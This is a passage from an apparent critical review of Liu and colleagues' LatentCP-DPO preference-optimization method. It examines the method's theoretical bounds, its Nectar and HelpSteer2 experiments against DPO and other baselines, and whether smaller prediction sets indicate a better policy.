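$$\Psi=\min\Big\{1,\;\varepsilon^2+(1-\varepsilon^2)\Big(\eta+\gamma+\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{cal}}}\Big)\Big\}.$$

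The first term, $\mathcal E$, measures how far the best available policy is from the true reward gaps. $\Psi$ is the effect of the conformal sets, where $\eta$ is the share of pairs whose label set does not contain exactly one outcome. The last term shrinks as the number of unlabelled pairs, $n_{\text{opt}}$, grows relative to the complexity $d$ of the policy class. $C_1$ depends on the largest reward gap allowed, and $C_2$ is a coverage coefficient that grows when errors on the data's pairs are smaller than errors on the policy's own responses.

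Lowering $\gamma$ reduces $\varepsilon$ but tends to raise $\eta$, because larger prediction sets contain both outcomes more often. The quality of the pilot policy affects the bound only through $\eta$. The bound is too large for practical use, since $C_1$ is at least 27,000 even if no gap exceeds 1. PEPO's bound is similarly uninformative for language models.

More unlabelled data reduce only the last term, and Liu and colleagues show that this is a real limit of the method. For a constructed problem, they prove a lower bound of

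$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;c\left[\frac{d}{n_{\text{opt}}}+(1-2\varepsilon)^2\Big(\gamma+\frac1{n_{\text{cal}}}\Big)\right]$$

with probability at least 1/16, where $c$ depends only on $\beta$ and the largest gap. In the construction, annotators are evenly split on one rare prompt, but the pilot data happen to contain only votes for the same response. Calibration often misses the mistake, so the policy learns a gap where there should be none. The required pilot sample is extremely improbable, since almost every labelled pair must come from that rare prompt.

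A simpler example by Liu and colleagues is more convincing, because it holds for every sample. With one prompt and two responses, the trained gap can only be $0$ or $\pm\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, capped at the largest gap allowed, so any other true gap leaves an error. Suppose the true gap is 3, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.95, while LatentCP-DPO gives it 0.80 at best, for a loss of 0.15. The untrained reference loses 0.86, so the method still helps. But plain DPO would learn the gap of 3 from many labels for the pair, while LatentCP-DPO would stay biased with any amount of data unless the developer also changed $\varepsilon$.

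The bias may be small when many pairs share the same parameters. In a synthetic experiment with 48 pairs and known rewards, the policy's loss fell from 0.00057 with 128 unlabelled examples to 0.000027 with about a million, and levelled off just below that. The policy class had only one free parameter and contained the best policy, which makes the task much easier than training a language model.

### The Nectar experiment

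The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, with $\beta = 0.1$ and six ranked responses per prompt. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to such rankings. In this model, annotators choose the best response with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, then repeat the process with the remaining responses. A prediction set contains some of the 720 possible rankings of six responses. The worst case no longer has a closed form, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with an iterative algorithm.

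The pilot trained on 3,000 labelled prompts, and calibration used another 1,500. Each final policy trained on 3,000 or 4,000 prompts without their labels (the main text and the appendix give different numbers). To compare methods, Liu and colleagues turned each trained policy's implicit rewards into prediction sets for 3,000 test prompts, then averaged the set sizes over three seeds and 50 coverage levels between 75% and 95%.

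| Method | Average prediction set, of 720 rankings |
|---|---|
| LatentCP-DPO | 372 |
| DPO | 383 |
| CFA (weights pairs by conformal reliability), adapted | 383 |
| ROPO, adapted | 414 |
| DPOP | 447 |
| SimPO | 489 |

A policy whose implicit rewards carried no information would need sets of about 612 rankings. LatentCP-DPO's sets were 2.78% smaller than DPO's and were the smallest at 49 of the 50 levels. The levels share the same policies and test prompts, so they provide far fewer than 50 independent confirmations. The two methods ranked pairs with similar accuracy, 66.6% and 66.5%. DPO also needed larger sets on two Llama models.

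At the chosen setting, the sets provided little guidance for training. With $\varepsilon = 0.67$, a reward is compatible if it gives the prediction set a probability of at least one third. Equal rewards make all 720 rankings equally likely, so they are compatible with any set of at least 240 rankings. When a prompt's set is that large, the worst-case objective is optimized when the policy's six implicit rewards are equal, because unequal rewards do worse if annotators are indifferent. At 80% coverage, the final policies' sets averaged about 300 rankings, and the pilot's sets, which determined the training targets, were larger. For a prompt with an average-sized set, training therefore pulled the policy back towards the reference.

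Liu and colleagues report that even at $\gamma = 0.28$, only 28% of prompts had a reward set in which any two responses always came in the same order, and the share was lower at smaller $\gamma$. The gain over DPO may therefore come mostly from stronger regularisation. A useful control would be DPO with a similar pull towards the reference policy on randomly chosen prompts.

In tests with known rewards, Liu and colleagues compared LatentCP-DPO with a more extreme form of pessimism that allows every distribution over rankings. LatentCP-DPO reduced the policy's loss by 91% to 96%. In the version with Nectar prompts, the extreme method ranked exactly half the pairs correctly, the same as guessing. These tests show that the conformal constraint makes pessimism usable, but they don't include a DPO policy, the comparison a developer would want.

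### Overfitting with noisy labels

The strongest result comes from a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B on HelpSteer2. Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels and ran both methods with eight random seeds.

| | DPO, 4 epochs | DPO, 8 epochs | LatentCP-DPO, 4 epochs | LatentCP-DPO, 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on clean test labels | 0.682 | 0.734 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Test accuracy | 57.1% | 54.1% | about 57.4% | about 57.4% |

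DPO's loss on its noisy training labels fell from 0.328 to 0.114 over the same period, the overfitting one would expect from an unbounded target gap. LatentCP-DPO avoided it. But guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, so neither method had learned much, and DPO stopped after four epochs did almost as well as LatentCP-DPO.

Setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$ also happened to suit the label noise, because the method then trains confident pairs towards a probability of 80%, exactly how often the labels were right. Comparing the method with DPO using ordinary label smoothing at 20% would show whether the conformal sets contribute anything more.

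With the original labels, LatentCP-DPO averaged 59.7% accuracy over three seeds, against 58.4% for DPO. This 1.3-point gain could be due to chance, since the standard error of one accuracy on 1,200 test pairs is about 1.4 points. The label sets were practically the same size, averaging 1.665 and 1.666 outcomes, so about two-thirds of pairs had both outcomes in their sets.

### Whether smaller prediction sets mean a better policy

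A prediction set measures how well a policy's implicit rewards rank responses from another source. It does not depend on how much probability the policy gives to any other text. Two policies with the same implicit reward gaps therefore have the same prediction sets, even if one gives nearly all of its probability to unrelated text.

Pairwise accuracy has the same weakness, and in the 2024 scaling-law study it predicted the quality of a policy's text poorly. When Liu and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on HelpSteer2 with $\alpha = 0.3$, accuracy peaked at 60.6% with $\gamma = 0.14$, which trains confident pairs towards a gap of only 0.13. A policy can thus rank pairs slightly better while barely changing how often it would write the preferred response.

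Only one test evaluated text that the policies wrote. Liu and colleagues had the Nectar policies answer 128 prompts and scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model. LatentCP-DPO averaged 0.1247 and DPO averaged 0.1238. Across the three reported attributes, the largest difference was 0.005, for instruction following, where scores were around 0.81. Such small differences on so few prompts are not good evidence that LatentCP-DPO produces better answers than DPO.
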